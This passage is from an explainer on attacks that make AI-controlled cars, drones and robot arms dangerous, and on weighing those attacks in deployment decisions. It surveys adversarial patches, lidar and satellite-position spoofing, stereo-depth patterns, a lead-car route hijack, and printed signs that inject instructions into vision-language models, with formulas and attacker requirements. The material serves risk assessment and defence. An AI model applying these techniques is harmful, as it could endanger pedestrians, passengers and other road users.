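# Attacks that make AI-controlled machines physically dangerous, and how to weigh them against the benefits of deployment

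## AI-controlled machines, their attackers and the decision to deploy

An AI-controlled machine is a vehicle, drone or robot in which trained models turn sensor readings into movement, with no person at the controls. Driverless taxis are the most familiar kind. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had opened its service to the public in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California, the state regulator counted 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

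AI-controlled machines sometimes hurt people by accident. They can also hurt people because an attacker intends harm or wants to see what will happen. An attacker might alter a road sign, hide an instruction where a robot's model will read it, or break into the server that sends a fleet its software. The attacker doesn't need to operate the controls, because the machine's own models turn the false input into movement. Whoever decides whether the machine may enter service has to judge how much danger such attacks add and weigh it against the good the machine would do.

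### From sensor reading to steering command

A driverless car is on a city street when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The car carries several kinds of sensor because each has blind spots. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, captures exact three-dimensional shape. Cameras capture details that lidar cannot, such as the words on a sign or the colour of a traffic light. Radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust.

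In the next stage, perception, software matches the lidar distances to the pixels of the camera images and produces a list of objects, such as a van, or a person moving left at walking pace. The car also works out its own position, a step called localisation, with the help of a detailed stored map. A planning stage then predicts what everyone nearby will do and computes a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. Control turns the trajectory into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. As the car moves, the sensors take new readings and the cycle repeats within a fraction of a second. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division into perception, localisation, planning and control, which engineers often shorten to "sense, plan, act".

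*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes Waymo's refined version of this design, in which a fast network fuses the three kinds of sensor data. A slower vision-language model, which processes images and text together, handles unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead when the lanes look clear. A decoder uses both outputs to generate the trajectory. A separate validation layer then checks the trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks it if it fails.

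Each stage treats the previous stage's output as fact, or nearly so. If perception leaves the pedestrian off its list, planning will treat the space as empty and plot a path through it. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that the stages rarely pass on their uncertainty explicitly, so a machine often continues at speed when it should slow down and take another reading. The validation layer helps against a bad plan, but it is less clear whether it helps against a pedestrian that perception has missed. Waymo calls the layer independent, although in its 2025 description the decoder that produces the trajectory also supplies signals for validating it.

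Some developers have dropped most of the intermediate stages. In an end-to-end system, a single model maps sensor inputs directly to steering and braking. The robot equivalent, a vision-language-action model, turns camera images and an instruction in words directly into movements. Tesla and the startup Wayve both promote the single-model design for cars. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, has said that the modular approach was "so much easier to debug" but that writing human values into code proved very hard. Waymo objects that it is hard to see how a pure pixels-to-steering model reaches a decision. Waymo is a competitor, but its point about checking holds. An engineer can test a system that produces an object list by putting a known pedestrian in the scene and checking that the list includes it, but if the model produces no list, the engineer can inspect only the final movement.

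Self-driving products differ less than their marketing suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo also trains its whole network end to end, and that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo told an interviewer that "end-to-end" describes how a network learns and does not specify how many parts it has. For judging an attack, the design's label therefore matters less than whether the machine produces some intermediate output, between image and movement, that a second system could check against different sensor data.

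### Hazard, risk and intent

Safety engineers give distinct, fixed meanings to words that people use interchangeably in ordinary speech. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a two-tonne car moving near people. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people come near the hazard, how often something goes wrong, and whether people can get out of the way. Residual risk is what remains after protective measures. By these definitions, no machine is free of risk, and "safety" means only that the residual risk is at a level society accepts.

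An attack, unlike an accident, is intentional. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) uses this distinction to define safety as protection from unintentional harm and security as protection from intentional harm. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, instead distinguishes them by the direction of harm. Safety keeps a system from harming its surroundings, while security keeps hostile people or conditions in the surroundings from harming the system.

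Either distinction between safety and security is hard to apply to machines that move. If someone fires laser pulses at a car's lidar to corrupt its readings and the car hits a cyclist, the system has both been harmed by its surroundings and caused harm to them. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes this kind of lidar spoofing as both a security incident and a safety incident, and adds that an unlucky reflection could trigger the same failure without an attacker.

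Intent still matters, for a practical reason: it spoils the statistics. Engineers can estimate accident rates from past data, but an attacker adapts. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) puts the difference in mathematical terms. In symbols, a designer who worries about accidents chooses a design $d$ that minimises average harm,

$$\min_d \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,[L(d,x)],$$

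where $x$ is a situation from the ordinary run of traffic $P$ and $L$ is the harm that results. A designer who worries about attackers has to minimise the worst harm that any attack $a$ in the available set $A$ can cause:

$$\min_d \; \max_{a \in A} \; L(d,a).$$

The 200 million driverless miles that Waymo reported in August 2026 are good evidence about $P$ but weak evidence about $A$, because an attacker can pick a situation that those miles never contained. If $A$ includes every conceivable attack, the worst case is always a catastrophe, for an ordinary car as much as for a driverless one, so the calculation is useful only once someone has specified what belongs in $A$.

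### Three attackers

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can reach. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), similarly classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Attacks that rely on knowledge of the target model's inner workings are called white-box, and those that don't are called black-box.

One possible attacker is a prankster with a printed sign who wants to see a car stop dead or swerve. The prankster knows nothing about the AI model controlling the car and can affect cars at only one street corner, until somebody takes the sign down. The prankster may not want to hurt anyone, but a rear-end collision could still injure people.

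A criminal targeting one passenger has a harder job than a prankster, who can attack any car. The criminal needs a particular car to fail at a particular moment, and so has to learn the route and perhaps something about the model. But the failure may be mild. When a driverless car cannot continue safely, it enters a safe fallback state, such as a stop at the roadside. A kidnapper succeeds if the car pulls over and waits, so a safety case that counts every stop as harmless omits this kind of attack.

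A state that wants to attack a whole fleet has money, years of patience and possibly a supplier inside the manufacturer's supply chain. It would look for a fleet-wide attack, one that affects many machines at once because they share software or a control server. To guard against such attackers, the US government announced a ban on certain sales and imports of connected vehicles whose hardware or software has close enough ties to China or Russia (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Finalizes Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chains*, 2025). When the Commerce Department proposed the rule, officials said that hostile governments could even control cars remotely as they drove through American neighbourhoods, The Record reported. This claim is a judgement about what such a government could do, so it deserves less weight than a demonstration would.

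A developer's assurance that a machine resists attack means very little until the developer says which attackers it covers, because the same car can be acceptably secure against a prankster but defenseless against a government.

### Three ways in

For a decision about deployment, it is simpler to ask what the attacker touches than to divide these machines into layers, as surveys of the field do in more detail than the decision needs. Feng and colleagues use four layers, from sensors and motors up through operating software and decision models to cloud services. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which reviews more than 500 papers, uses five.

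Some attackers manipulate what the machine senses. They usually use an adversarial example, which is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong output. An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern that has this effect when a camera records it. Lasers can also corrupt lidar readings, and false radio signals can corrupt satellite positioning. An attacker can carry out many of these attacks from the street, without access to the machine itself.

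Other attacks target the instructions a machine receives or the data it learns from. In prompt injection, an attacker places text where a model will read it and treat it as an instruction. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants during training and a trigger later activates. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that a robot's model can inherit a backdoor from the language model it is built on, whose training data the robot's builders often cannot inspect.

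The remaining route is through the software that operates the machine, meaning its operating system, network connections and update server. Sinha and colleagues note that many of the models that control robots are too large to run fully on board. Such a robot depends on a remote computer, and an intruder on the link between them may be able to intercept the sensor data or issue motion commands. Driverless cars also rely on remote services for maps, diagnostics and updates. An attacker who compromises a shared server can reach every machine that uses it.

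Attackers can combine these routes. For example, an intruder on the network can falsify a robot's sensor data by editing a warning sign out of its camera images.

Fooling a model does not by itself hurt anyone. An attack succeeds at the model level when it makes one model produce a wrong output, and at the system level when it changes what the whole machine does. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues trace attacks along the full chain, from an altered object in the street to a changed input, a wrong prediction, a wrong movement and a crash. They started with 9,748 papers and kept 21. That ratio exaggerates how scarce such work is, because they removed most of the papers by filtering on venue and title. But even at the last stage, they were still discarding papers that reported a model's mistake without showing what the vehicle did next.

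### Why a body makes the damage worse

Attacks on a disembodied model such as a chatbot typically yield harmful content, which a person usually still has to read and act on, while attacks on a robot can directly cause property damage, bodily injury or an intrusion into someone's home. Sinha and colleagues treat this as the central difference in their September 2026 paper on generalist robots, which carry out physical tasks given in ordinary language. The paper sorts the dangers under three headings.

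Contextual hazards depend on the changing situation around the robot. Some are plainly physical, such as a collision. Others take common sense to recognise, such as leaving plastic on a stove or handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, and measuring distances would not reveal them. Misalignment covers behaviour that goes against what people want even though the user meant well, such as crushing the crisps when picking up a bag of them. Adversarial actors are people who misuse a robot's abilities or exploit weaknesses in its technology. They range from a user who idly tests whether the robot will obey a mildly unsafe request to an attacker who crafts instructions to injure somebody.

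In practice the headings overlap, which is useful to someone assessing attacks. An attacker only has to steer the robot towards existing hazards, such as the stove, the knives and the stairs. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that the opportunities for attack grow with the number of skills a robot has. A household robot has many more than a car, which can steer, brake and accelerate. Their taxonomy can help an assessor find dangers but not estimate how large they are, because they reason about hypothetical machines and report no experiments.

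Ma and colleagues explain how small errors become large ones. The effect of a movement depends on the physical state, so an arm swing that is harmless in an empty room can break a jaw in a crowded one. Errors also compound, since each movement changes what the sensors record next, and steps that are safe one at a time can add up to a dangerous sequence. No one can reverse an injury the way they would delete a sentence. A filter that checks only wording will miss much of this because, as Feng and colleagues observe, a harmlessly worded instruction may still produce a hazardous action.

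### Who decides, and between what

The developer decides whether a version is fit for release. Waymo says it deploys an improved automated driver only after using its safety framework to confirm "the absence of unreasonable risk". The operator, such as a taxi firm, hospital or warehouse, decides where and when to run the machine. Waymo does much of both jobs, which leaves the regulator as the main outside judge. A regulator can also raise questions that a company has less reason to ask, such as what happens to ambulances if every robotaxi in a city stops at once.

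All of them choose between deploying, restricting and waiting. Deploying means accepting the residual risk. Restricting usually means narrowing the operating domain, which is the set of places, speeds and conditions in which the machine may run. Khlaaf treats a defined domain as necessary for assessing risk at all, because nobody can list the hazards of a system that might be used anywhere. Waiting means keeping the machine out of service until the evidence or the defences improve, but any injuries it would have prevented in the meantime will still happen.

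The decision to deploy depends on more than a risk assessment. The British product regulator, OPSS, defines risk evaluation as the step that combines the assessment with policy considerations, including public perception and wider social concerns. The decision also depends on the threat model. Keeping a robotaxi to low speeds in a few districts limits what a prankster can do with a printed sign, but it does much less against a state with access to the update server, because such an attacker could rewrite a speed limit that exists only in software.

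## Attacks on what the machine senses

A camera records whatever light reaches it, and a satellite receiver processes whatever radio signals arrive on the right frequency, so an attacker on the street can feed false input to either. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists the input as one of three targets in a vehicle's vision system, alongside the training data and the model. The attacker's difficulty is finding a change to the input that still causes the wrong movement when the machine is moving, the light is poor and other sensors disagree.

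### Why a small change can flip an output

An image model computes a score for each possible answer and outputs the one with the highest score. In the simplest such model, the score is a weighted sum, $s = \sum_i w_i x_i$, where $x_i$ is one of the image's brightness values and $w_i$ is its weight, which is set during training. An attacker who knows the weights can raise each value with a positive weight by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and lower each value with a negative weight by the same amount. Each of these changes raises the score, for a total increase of $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$.

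A one-megapixel colour image has three million brightness values. Suppose every weight has a size of 0.001 and the attacker shifts each value by 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the smallest step a normal screen can show. Each shift adds 0.000004 to the score, but together they add 12. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by less than 0.01. A model can therefore work well on grainy or dirty images and still fail on a deliberate pattern that is no stronger.

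Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they often respond to small changes enough like one for the same trick to work. The attacker computes the gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel on the output, and changes the pixels accordingly. Training doesn't prevent this because it rewards correct answers on images like those in the training set, which doesn't guarantee correct answers on images that only an attacker would make.

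A sticker covers only a small part of the view but can change that part as strongly as ink allows. In vision-language-action models, the attacker has another advantage, which *VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) calls attention hijacking. When such a model computes its next movement, it gives each part of the image a share of attention, and the shares add up to one. A sticker that draws a large share leaves less for the gripper and the object it should grasp.

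### How an attacker chooses the pattern

A pattern tuned to one photograph may stop working once the car has moved a metre. Attackers therefore look for a pattern that works on average over many views:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta\in C}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim T}\Big[\ell\big(f(\xi(x_\delta)),\,y^{*}\big)\Big],\qquad x_\delta=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta .$$

Here $x$ is a camera image and $\delta$ is the pattern. The mask $m$ is a grid with ones where the patch sits and zeros elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, so $x_\delta$ is the image with the patch pasted in. Each $\xi$ is a random change in viewing conditions, such as distance, angle or lighting, and $T$ is the range the attacker draws from. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the output of the model $f$ is from $y^{*}$, the output the attacker wants, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages that loss over the sampled conditions. $C$ is the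 set of patterns a printer can reproduce, and $\delta^{*}$ is the one with the lowest average loss.

Yin and Zhang use this form with a different loss, which rewards the attention a patch attracts. A black-box attacker, who can't see inside the model, can try two slightly different patterns, compare the outputs and infer which way to adjust. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked robot arms this way in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*. An attacker can also optimise the pattern on a model they own and hope that it transfers to the target.

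### Signs, disguised cars and lane markings

In the best-known early example, from 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and an image classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign. The classifier didn't control a vehicle, so the attack succeeded only at the model level.

An attacker can hide a sign with a pattern that lowers the detector's score for it below the reporting threshold, or invent one by raising the score where no sign stands. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes an experiment in which a projector cast false traffic signs and a vehicle's vision system treated them as real. Projected light leaves nothing behind for an investigator to find. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, reviews one attack in which the projector ran only in short bursts to evade anomaly-detection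 software.

A car that misses a stop sign may drive into the junction and endanger pedestrians and cross traffic. One that responds to a sign that isn't there may brake suddenly and endanger the people behind it. The attacker has to reach the sign, or a spot with a clear line of sight to it, and in most published attacks also knows the target model or has a similar one. Zhang and colleagues add that the hidden-sign attack requires a car without map data showing the stop sign, since the car could otherwise use the map to stop.

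Tracking software keeps an object on its list through a few missed frames, so a pattern meant to hide the object must work in nearly every frame and from many angles. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, tried this by covering a whole car. They targeted models that merge several camera views into a single overhead map of the surroundings. They optimised a printed wrap on one such model, stuck it to a full-size Audi and photographed the car from various distances and angles. On models whose internals they had not used, the wrap hid an average of 51.18% of the cars that the same models detected in normal paint. In their simulated tests, a small patch did little better than ordinary paint.

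A rate near 50% may not be enough to defeat tracking, and no vehicle was using those images to drive. If the attack worked on the road, a following car could run into the disguised one. The attacker doesn't have to touch the victim's car but must wrap another vehicle, then either sit in it or leave it where a crash would hurt someone else.

Attacks on lane-keeping use the road surface. A lane-keeping system detects the lines on either side of the car, computes a path between them and steers along it. A pattern on the road that shifts the detected line also shifts the path, and the car follows it smoothly, with no jerk to warn a passenger. At 72 km/h, a heading error of only two degrees carries the car about 0.7 metres sideways every second. Zhang and colleagues trace this attack through to a car leaving the road, and on a two-way road it also endangers people in oncoming cars. The attacker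 must have access to the road surface and usually uses knowledge of the lane detector to optimise the pattern.

All of these attacks target cameras, and a pattern that hides a parked van from a camera doesn't change the van's shape in lidar. Researchers have seldom tested attacks on machines that combine the two. Zhang and colleagues found that only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in their tables had been evaluated under sensor fusion. Fusion doesn't guarantee safety, since some of the attacks they review use a specially shaped object that fools camera and lidar together. But a high success rate against a camera alone is weak evidence that an attack would work on a car that also carries lidar and radar.

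### Adding and removing obstacles in lidar

Lidar measures distance by timing the echo of a laser pulse. If the echo returns after $t$ seconds, the object is $ct/2$ away, where $c$ is the speed of light. An echo that arrives 67 billionths of a second late therefore makes the object appear ten metres too far away. An attacker who fires laser pulses at the sensor can add echoes from objects that don't exist or drown out the echoes of objects that do.

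In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), adding false points alone never made Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, detect an obstacle. A real car seven metres ahead returns many more points over a much wider angle than the attack could create. Later work arranged a small number of points so that the detection model would classify them as a vehicle. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes attacks meant to place a fake vehicle five to eight metres in front of the victim, with the attacker at the roadside or in a nearby car. In Apollo's simulator, a fake vehicle that close makes a fast-moving car brake hard.

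Newer lidars randomise the timing of their pulses, which makes a convincing nearby ghost much harder to produce. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a moving ghost farther away might be enough. The prediction stage would extend the ghost's path into the victim vehicle's lane, and the planner would brake to avoid the predicted collision.

Most of these experiments took place in laboratories or at walking pace. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) ran the most realistic test so far, described in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. They built a roadside device that finds a lidar up to 110 metres away and keeps lasers aimed at it. They tested it at night on a closed private road, with a licensed driver at the wheel. A pedestrian stood two metres to the side of the lane while the car approached at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, four times at each speed. The team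 then checked whether detection software would have found the pedestrian in the recorded lidar data.

They tested two lidars this way. One had pulse fingerprinting, in which the sensor sends pulses in coded pairs so that it can recognise its own echoes. Against that lidar, the attack needed partial knowledge of the scan timing. Against the lidar without fingerprinting it needed no such knowledge. These are the results at 60 km/h, next to the rate at which the software found the pedestrian when nobody was attacking:

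| Distance to pedestrian | No fingerprinting: attack success | No fingerprinting: found without attack | Fingerprinting: attack success | Fingerprinting: found without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |
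| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 32% |

A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time. With the lidar that lacks fingerprinting, the software found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 metres without an attack, but under attack it almost never did until the car was too close to stop in time. The close-range figures for the lidar with fingerprinting are hard to interpret because the software missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack.

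Sato and colleagues also attacked a self-driving vehicle running Autoware.ai, another open-source system. The vehicle normally stopped seven metres short of an inflatable mock car, but under attack it drove into the mock car. In a separate run, the team injected a ghost wall, and the vehicle stopped in front of it and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. The software in these runs detected obstacles by grouping nearby lidar points rather than by using a trained model, so removing the mock car's points was enough to hide it.

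The self-driving vehicle was travelling at only 5 km/h when it hit the mock car and at up to 15 km/h when it met the wall. At 60 km/h it would have 144 times as much kinetic energy as at 5 km/h. No test combined high speed with a self-driving vehicle. Sato and colleagues think the crash is very likely feasible at high speed, and the two parts of their evidence are consistent, but this conclusion is still an inference. It also assumes that no camera or radar detects the pedestrian in time to prevent the crash.

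An attack that removes an obstacle endangers whoever the lidar no longer detects. An attack that adds a false one endangers passengers and following traffic, and could also be used to strand a chosen passenger. The attacker must have a clear view of the sensor from a straight, flat stretch of road and know the lidar's height. Injecting the false wall also required a lidar with a predictable scan pattern, which many newer models lack. The device was expensive, so a well-funded criminal or a government seems a more likely user than a prankster.

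### Moving the vehicle's estimated position

A satellite receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Radio waves travel about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so false signals with slightly different timing produce a different position. In what Zhang and colleagues call a carry-off attack, the attacker first sends false signals that match the genuine ones, then strengthens them until the receiver locks on to them, and only then starts to shift the calculated position.

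If the car's estimate of its position drifts one metre to the left, the controller steers one metre to the right to compensate, although the car was on course. A car 1.9 metres wide in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side, so a one-metre shift is enough to put it over the line, towards oncoming traffic or the pavement. A larger error can send it along the wrong route, which is mainly a danger to the passenger.

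Driverless cars combine the satellite position with motion sensors and with lidar or camera readings matched to a map, and these other sources usually override a false satellite signal. In one attack that Zhang and colleagues review, the attacker waits until the other sources are weak and the satellite position dominates, then pushes the car off the road in small steps. The attacker has to be within radio range and keep the signals aligned for a sustained period while the car moves. Even then, the attacker controls the position only to within a metre or so, which is accurate enough to force a car out of its lane but probably too crude to aim it at a particular person.

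Lidar matching is also vulnerable. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used false lidar returns to shift a real robot's estimated position during a long journey, and describes this as the first such attack outside simulation. Many drones hold their position with a downward-facing camera, and projected light can create false features on the ground that make them drift, especially at low altitude or indoors. Sound at the right pitch can also make a drone's motion sensors register movement that isn't happening, although the source must be close and well aligned.

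### Stripes that distort depth

Some cars and many robots estimate distance with a pair of cameras. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them, which is farther for nearby objects than for distant ones. The distance is $Z = fB/d$, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ is the gap between the cameras and $d$ is the shift in pixels.

Repeated patterns confuse the matching step, because one stripe looks much like the next. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses this with a matching cost $C(d)$, which is low when two points look alike. If the pattern repeats every $s$ pixels, then

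$$C(d)\approx C(d+ns)$$

for any whole number $n$, and several different shifts fit equally well. Take cameras half a metre apart with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, looking at a car ten metres away. The correct shift is 50 pixels. If stripes on the car repeat every 25 pixels, shifts of 25 and 75 pixels match just as well, and they put the car at 20 metres or at 6.7.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) describes a test of this weakness on a real vehicle. Sara Rampazzi's team, working with two Japanese universities, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. The perception system of the vehicle behind placed part of that car closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same fault in conventional matching algorithms and in AI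 models. Rampazzi says an ordinary striped fence can cause it too.

The announcement gives no success rates or distances. It says a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, which seems to conflict with *DepthVanish*, where plain repetition inside a patch barely worked and the system measured a true distance of 7 metres as 7.1. The two results may reflect different patterns and different software. Depending on which result applies, an attacker would need only a set of stripes or would have to optimise a pattern against a known model.

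The opposite error, in which an object blends into the background, is more dangerous. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers a whole vehicle in a texture designed to look consistent to both cameras. In a test with Apollo, the car behind kept its speed and lane and hit the textured vehicle. A human figure with such a texture blended into the background of the simulated depth map. An object that seems too near makes the car brake, which endangers the people behind the car, while an object that seems to be part of the background endangers whoever is inside it or wearing it. The attack matters only if the attacker can put the pattern on something in the victim's path and the victim's vehicle depends on stereo cameras.

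### A lead car that chooses the route

Most attacks on cars aim to cause a crash or a sudden stop. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that instead tries to bring a car to a destination the attacker chooses while it continues to drive normally. The system, JackZebra, uses a vehicle that drives ahead of the victim car with a screen on its back. The victim car's driving model works mainly from a front camera and outputs the path to follow.

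Before the attack, the software prepares a set of patterns, each of which steers the victim by a different angle. To make them reliable, it replaces the average over viewing conditions with the worst case:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{\delta_b,\,\delta_s}\;\ell(f,y^{*}).$$

The inner step searches for the background change $\delta_b$ and the disturbance $\delta_s$ in other signals, such as satellite positioning, that most weaken the pattern $\delta$. The outer step improves the pattern under those conditions. A careful designer uses the same approach with the roles reversed, planning for the worst attack.

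On the road, a rear-facing camera on the lead car tracks the victim. If the victim drifts from the attacker's route, the system calculates the steering angle needed to bring it back and displays the pattern that comes closest to producing that angle. The victim's navigation keeps steering it towards its real destination, so the lead car has to keep correcting. At a red light the screen goes blank, and the victim stops as it normally would.

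Sun and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, on two driving models, one of them a vision-language-action model. They took 13 ordinary routes and created three diversions from each, with one, two or three junctions. A diversion counted as successful if the victim came within six metres of the attacker's destination in the time allowed. The attack succeeded against each model on 34 of the 39 diversions. Across both models, it worked in 25 of 26 attempts with one junction but only 20 of 26 with three. Some failures came from simulator crashes, and others from narrow roads or traffic lights that separated the two cars. In a separate test of 14 combinations of weather and light, the attack fell short in three, two with heavy rain and one with low sun reflecting off the lead car.

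The diverted cars braked hard less often than cars following the same route on purpose, and they ran no red lights. In two of five cases they broke the stop-sign rule because they stopped behind the lead car but not again at the line. A passenger would be unlikely to notice anything wrong except the route.

The patterns' share of the diversion is less certain, because Sun and colleagues report no simulator run with the same lead car and a blank screen, and a driving model may tend to follow the vehicle ahead anyway. Their much smaller physical test did compare steering with and without a pattern. They set a model car to go straight indoors and used a phone as the screen. Without a pattern, the car steered within two degrees of straight ahead. The "left" pattern turned its wheels by 20.5 degrees on average, and the "right" pattern by 13.1 degrees in one room and 10 in another. So the patterns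 do steer a physical camera-driven car, although the model car followed only a short sequence of turns and was never diverted from a route.

The danger is to the passenger, who might be taken to a place where a kidnapper is waiting. A crash detector or a safe fallback state wouldn't help, because the car would detect nothing wrong. The attacker needs a vehicle and a screen, and must stay directly in front of the victim's car for the whole journey, but doesn't need to know the planned route. Knowing the car's driving model helps, but patterns made on one version of a model also worked on two others, which completed between 79% and 100% of the diverted route in four tests each. All three versions process images with the same type of network, so the attack would probably work less well on an unfamiliar design. The attack also depends on the car relying mainly on its camera. A car that gave more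 weight to its map and satellite position could reject the turn.

### Visual attacks on robot arms

Robot arms that run on vision-language-action models are easier targets than cars in at least one respect. Many rely on one or a few cameras, without lidar or a separate planner as a check on a bad image. An attacker can target such an arm by leaving a printed pattern on the table.

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports a test in which an 18-centimetre printed square faced a real robot arm's overhead camera. Over 50 trials per condition, the arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. Yin and Zhang ran 2,000 real-world trials in all. Under patch attack, the arm succeeded 23% of the time before they retrained its model to resist. Their attacker had full knowledge of the model.

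Yang and colleagues needed only the model's outputs, and they put the pattern on a ball with a radius of three centimetres. Across 13 simulated tasks, the ball cut the average success rates of two widely used models by 31.2% to 39.9%. In cluttered scenes with changing light, success fell to about 2%. Most of the effect carried over to a real two-armed robot.

These success rates measure how easily a pattern can disrupt a robot. An assessor can't treat them as rates of harm, because a failed task, such as the arm missing the bread, doesn't necessarily injure anyone.

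*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) is more worrying, because its patch makes the arm perform a movement that the attacker chose. In one test, a real arm was putting a slice of bread in a basket. When the researchers placed the printed patch in view, the arm moved to the attacker's chosen position and stayed still. It resumed its work when they removed the patch, and went back to that position when they returned it. In simulation, the patch made every task fail when the attacker knew the model. Without that knowledge, a patch altered to imitate the effects of printing and filming caused failure 79.3% of the time. An unaltered picture in the same place caused failure 39.5% of the time, so the mere presence of an unfamiliar object may account for about half of the failures in the 79.3% figure. Still, an arm that an attacker can freeze is a hazard if it is holding a hot pan or supporting a patient.

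The attacker may not need a new pattern for each target. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) optimises a single patch across several tasks, and the patch's position then determines which object the robot mishandles. Someone has to get the patch into the robot's workspace, which is difficult in a locked factory, but in a home a visitor could leave it on the counter.

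## Attacks through instructions and training data

If a kitchen robot's model can read, a visitor might disrupt it with a written note instead of a printed patch. Language models let robots and vehicles act on instructions in ordinary words, which an attacker can also supply, either by placing them in front of the machine while it works or by adding them to its model's training data.

### How language models came to plan for machines

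Older robots used planners that searched for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Engineers had to write down what each action requires and what it changes, and extend the list for each new setting. A large language model has learned much of this from text. It also lets people without training give a robot spoken orders, as DeGeurin (2026) explains in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*. If someone asks for a sliced apple, the model writes a task plan: find the apple, put it on the cutting board, find the knife, grab it, cut the apple. Ordinary control software then carries out each step.

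The plan can contain only actions that the robot's software offers. In Boston Dynamics' *Tools for your to do list with Spot and Gemini Robotics*, the engineers limited Google's model to moving between places, taking pictures, and identifying, grasping and placing objects. A short list limits what an attacker can do with a hijacked plan, but a robot that can only grasp and place things could still put a tea towel on a hot stove.

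Developers put language models in cars and drones for a different reason. They can't collect training data for every rare scene, and they hope that a model with general knowledge will handle the scenes they missed. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes several such systems, including DriveLM, a research system that asks a vision-language model a chain of questions, such as what is ahead and whether there is a pedestrian, before choosing an action.

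### Why words in view can work as commands

A vision-language model combines two inputs:

$$y = f_l\big(f_v(I),\, f_t(p)\big).$$

Here $I$ is the camera image and $p$ is the operator's instruction. The encoders $f_v$ and $f_t$ turn both into the same kind of numerical representation, and the language model $f_l$ generates the output $y$ from the two combined. Nothing in this structure separates the operator's words from words on a stranger's poster. Training can make the model favour the operator's words, but it doesn't guarantee that the model always will.

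A developer cannot simply train a driving model to ignore text, because the model has to act on detour signs and the boards road workers hold up, which are also instructions from strangers.

Unlike an adversarial patch, a sign used for prompt injection works through its meaning, so passers-by can read it and may notice the attack. But the attacker can start from plain language and doesn't need to know the model's inner workings. Writing the sign in another language makes it less conspicuous. DriveLM also turned left on commands in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, although pedestrians were crossing.

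### Printed signs that redirect cars and drones

Burbano and colleagues tested attacks that use signs on three tasks. In the first, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one for an emergency landing, and the attacker put a sign on the crowded roof. In the second, DriveLM chose a car's next action from street photographs, some of which showed people on a crossing. In the third, a drone searched for a police car using CloudTrack, which finds an object from a description, and the attacker labelled a civilian car as a police car.

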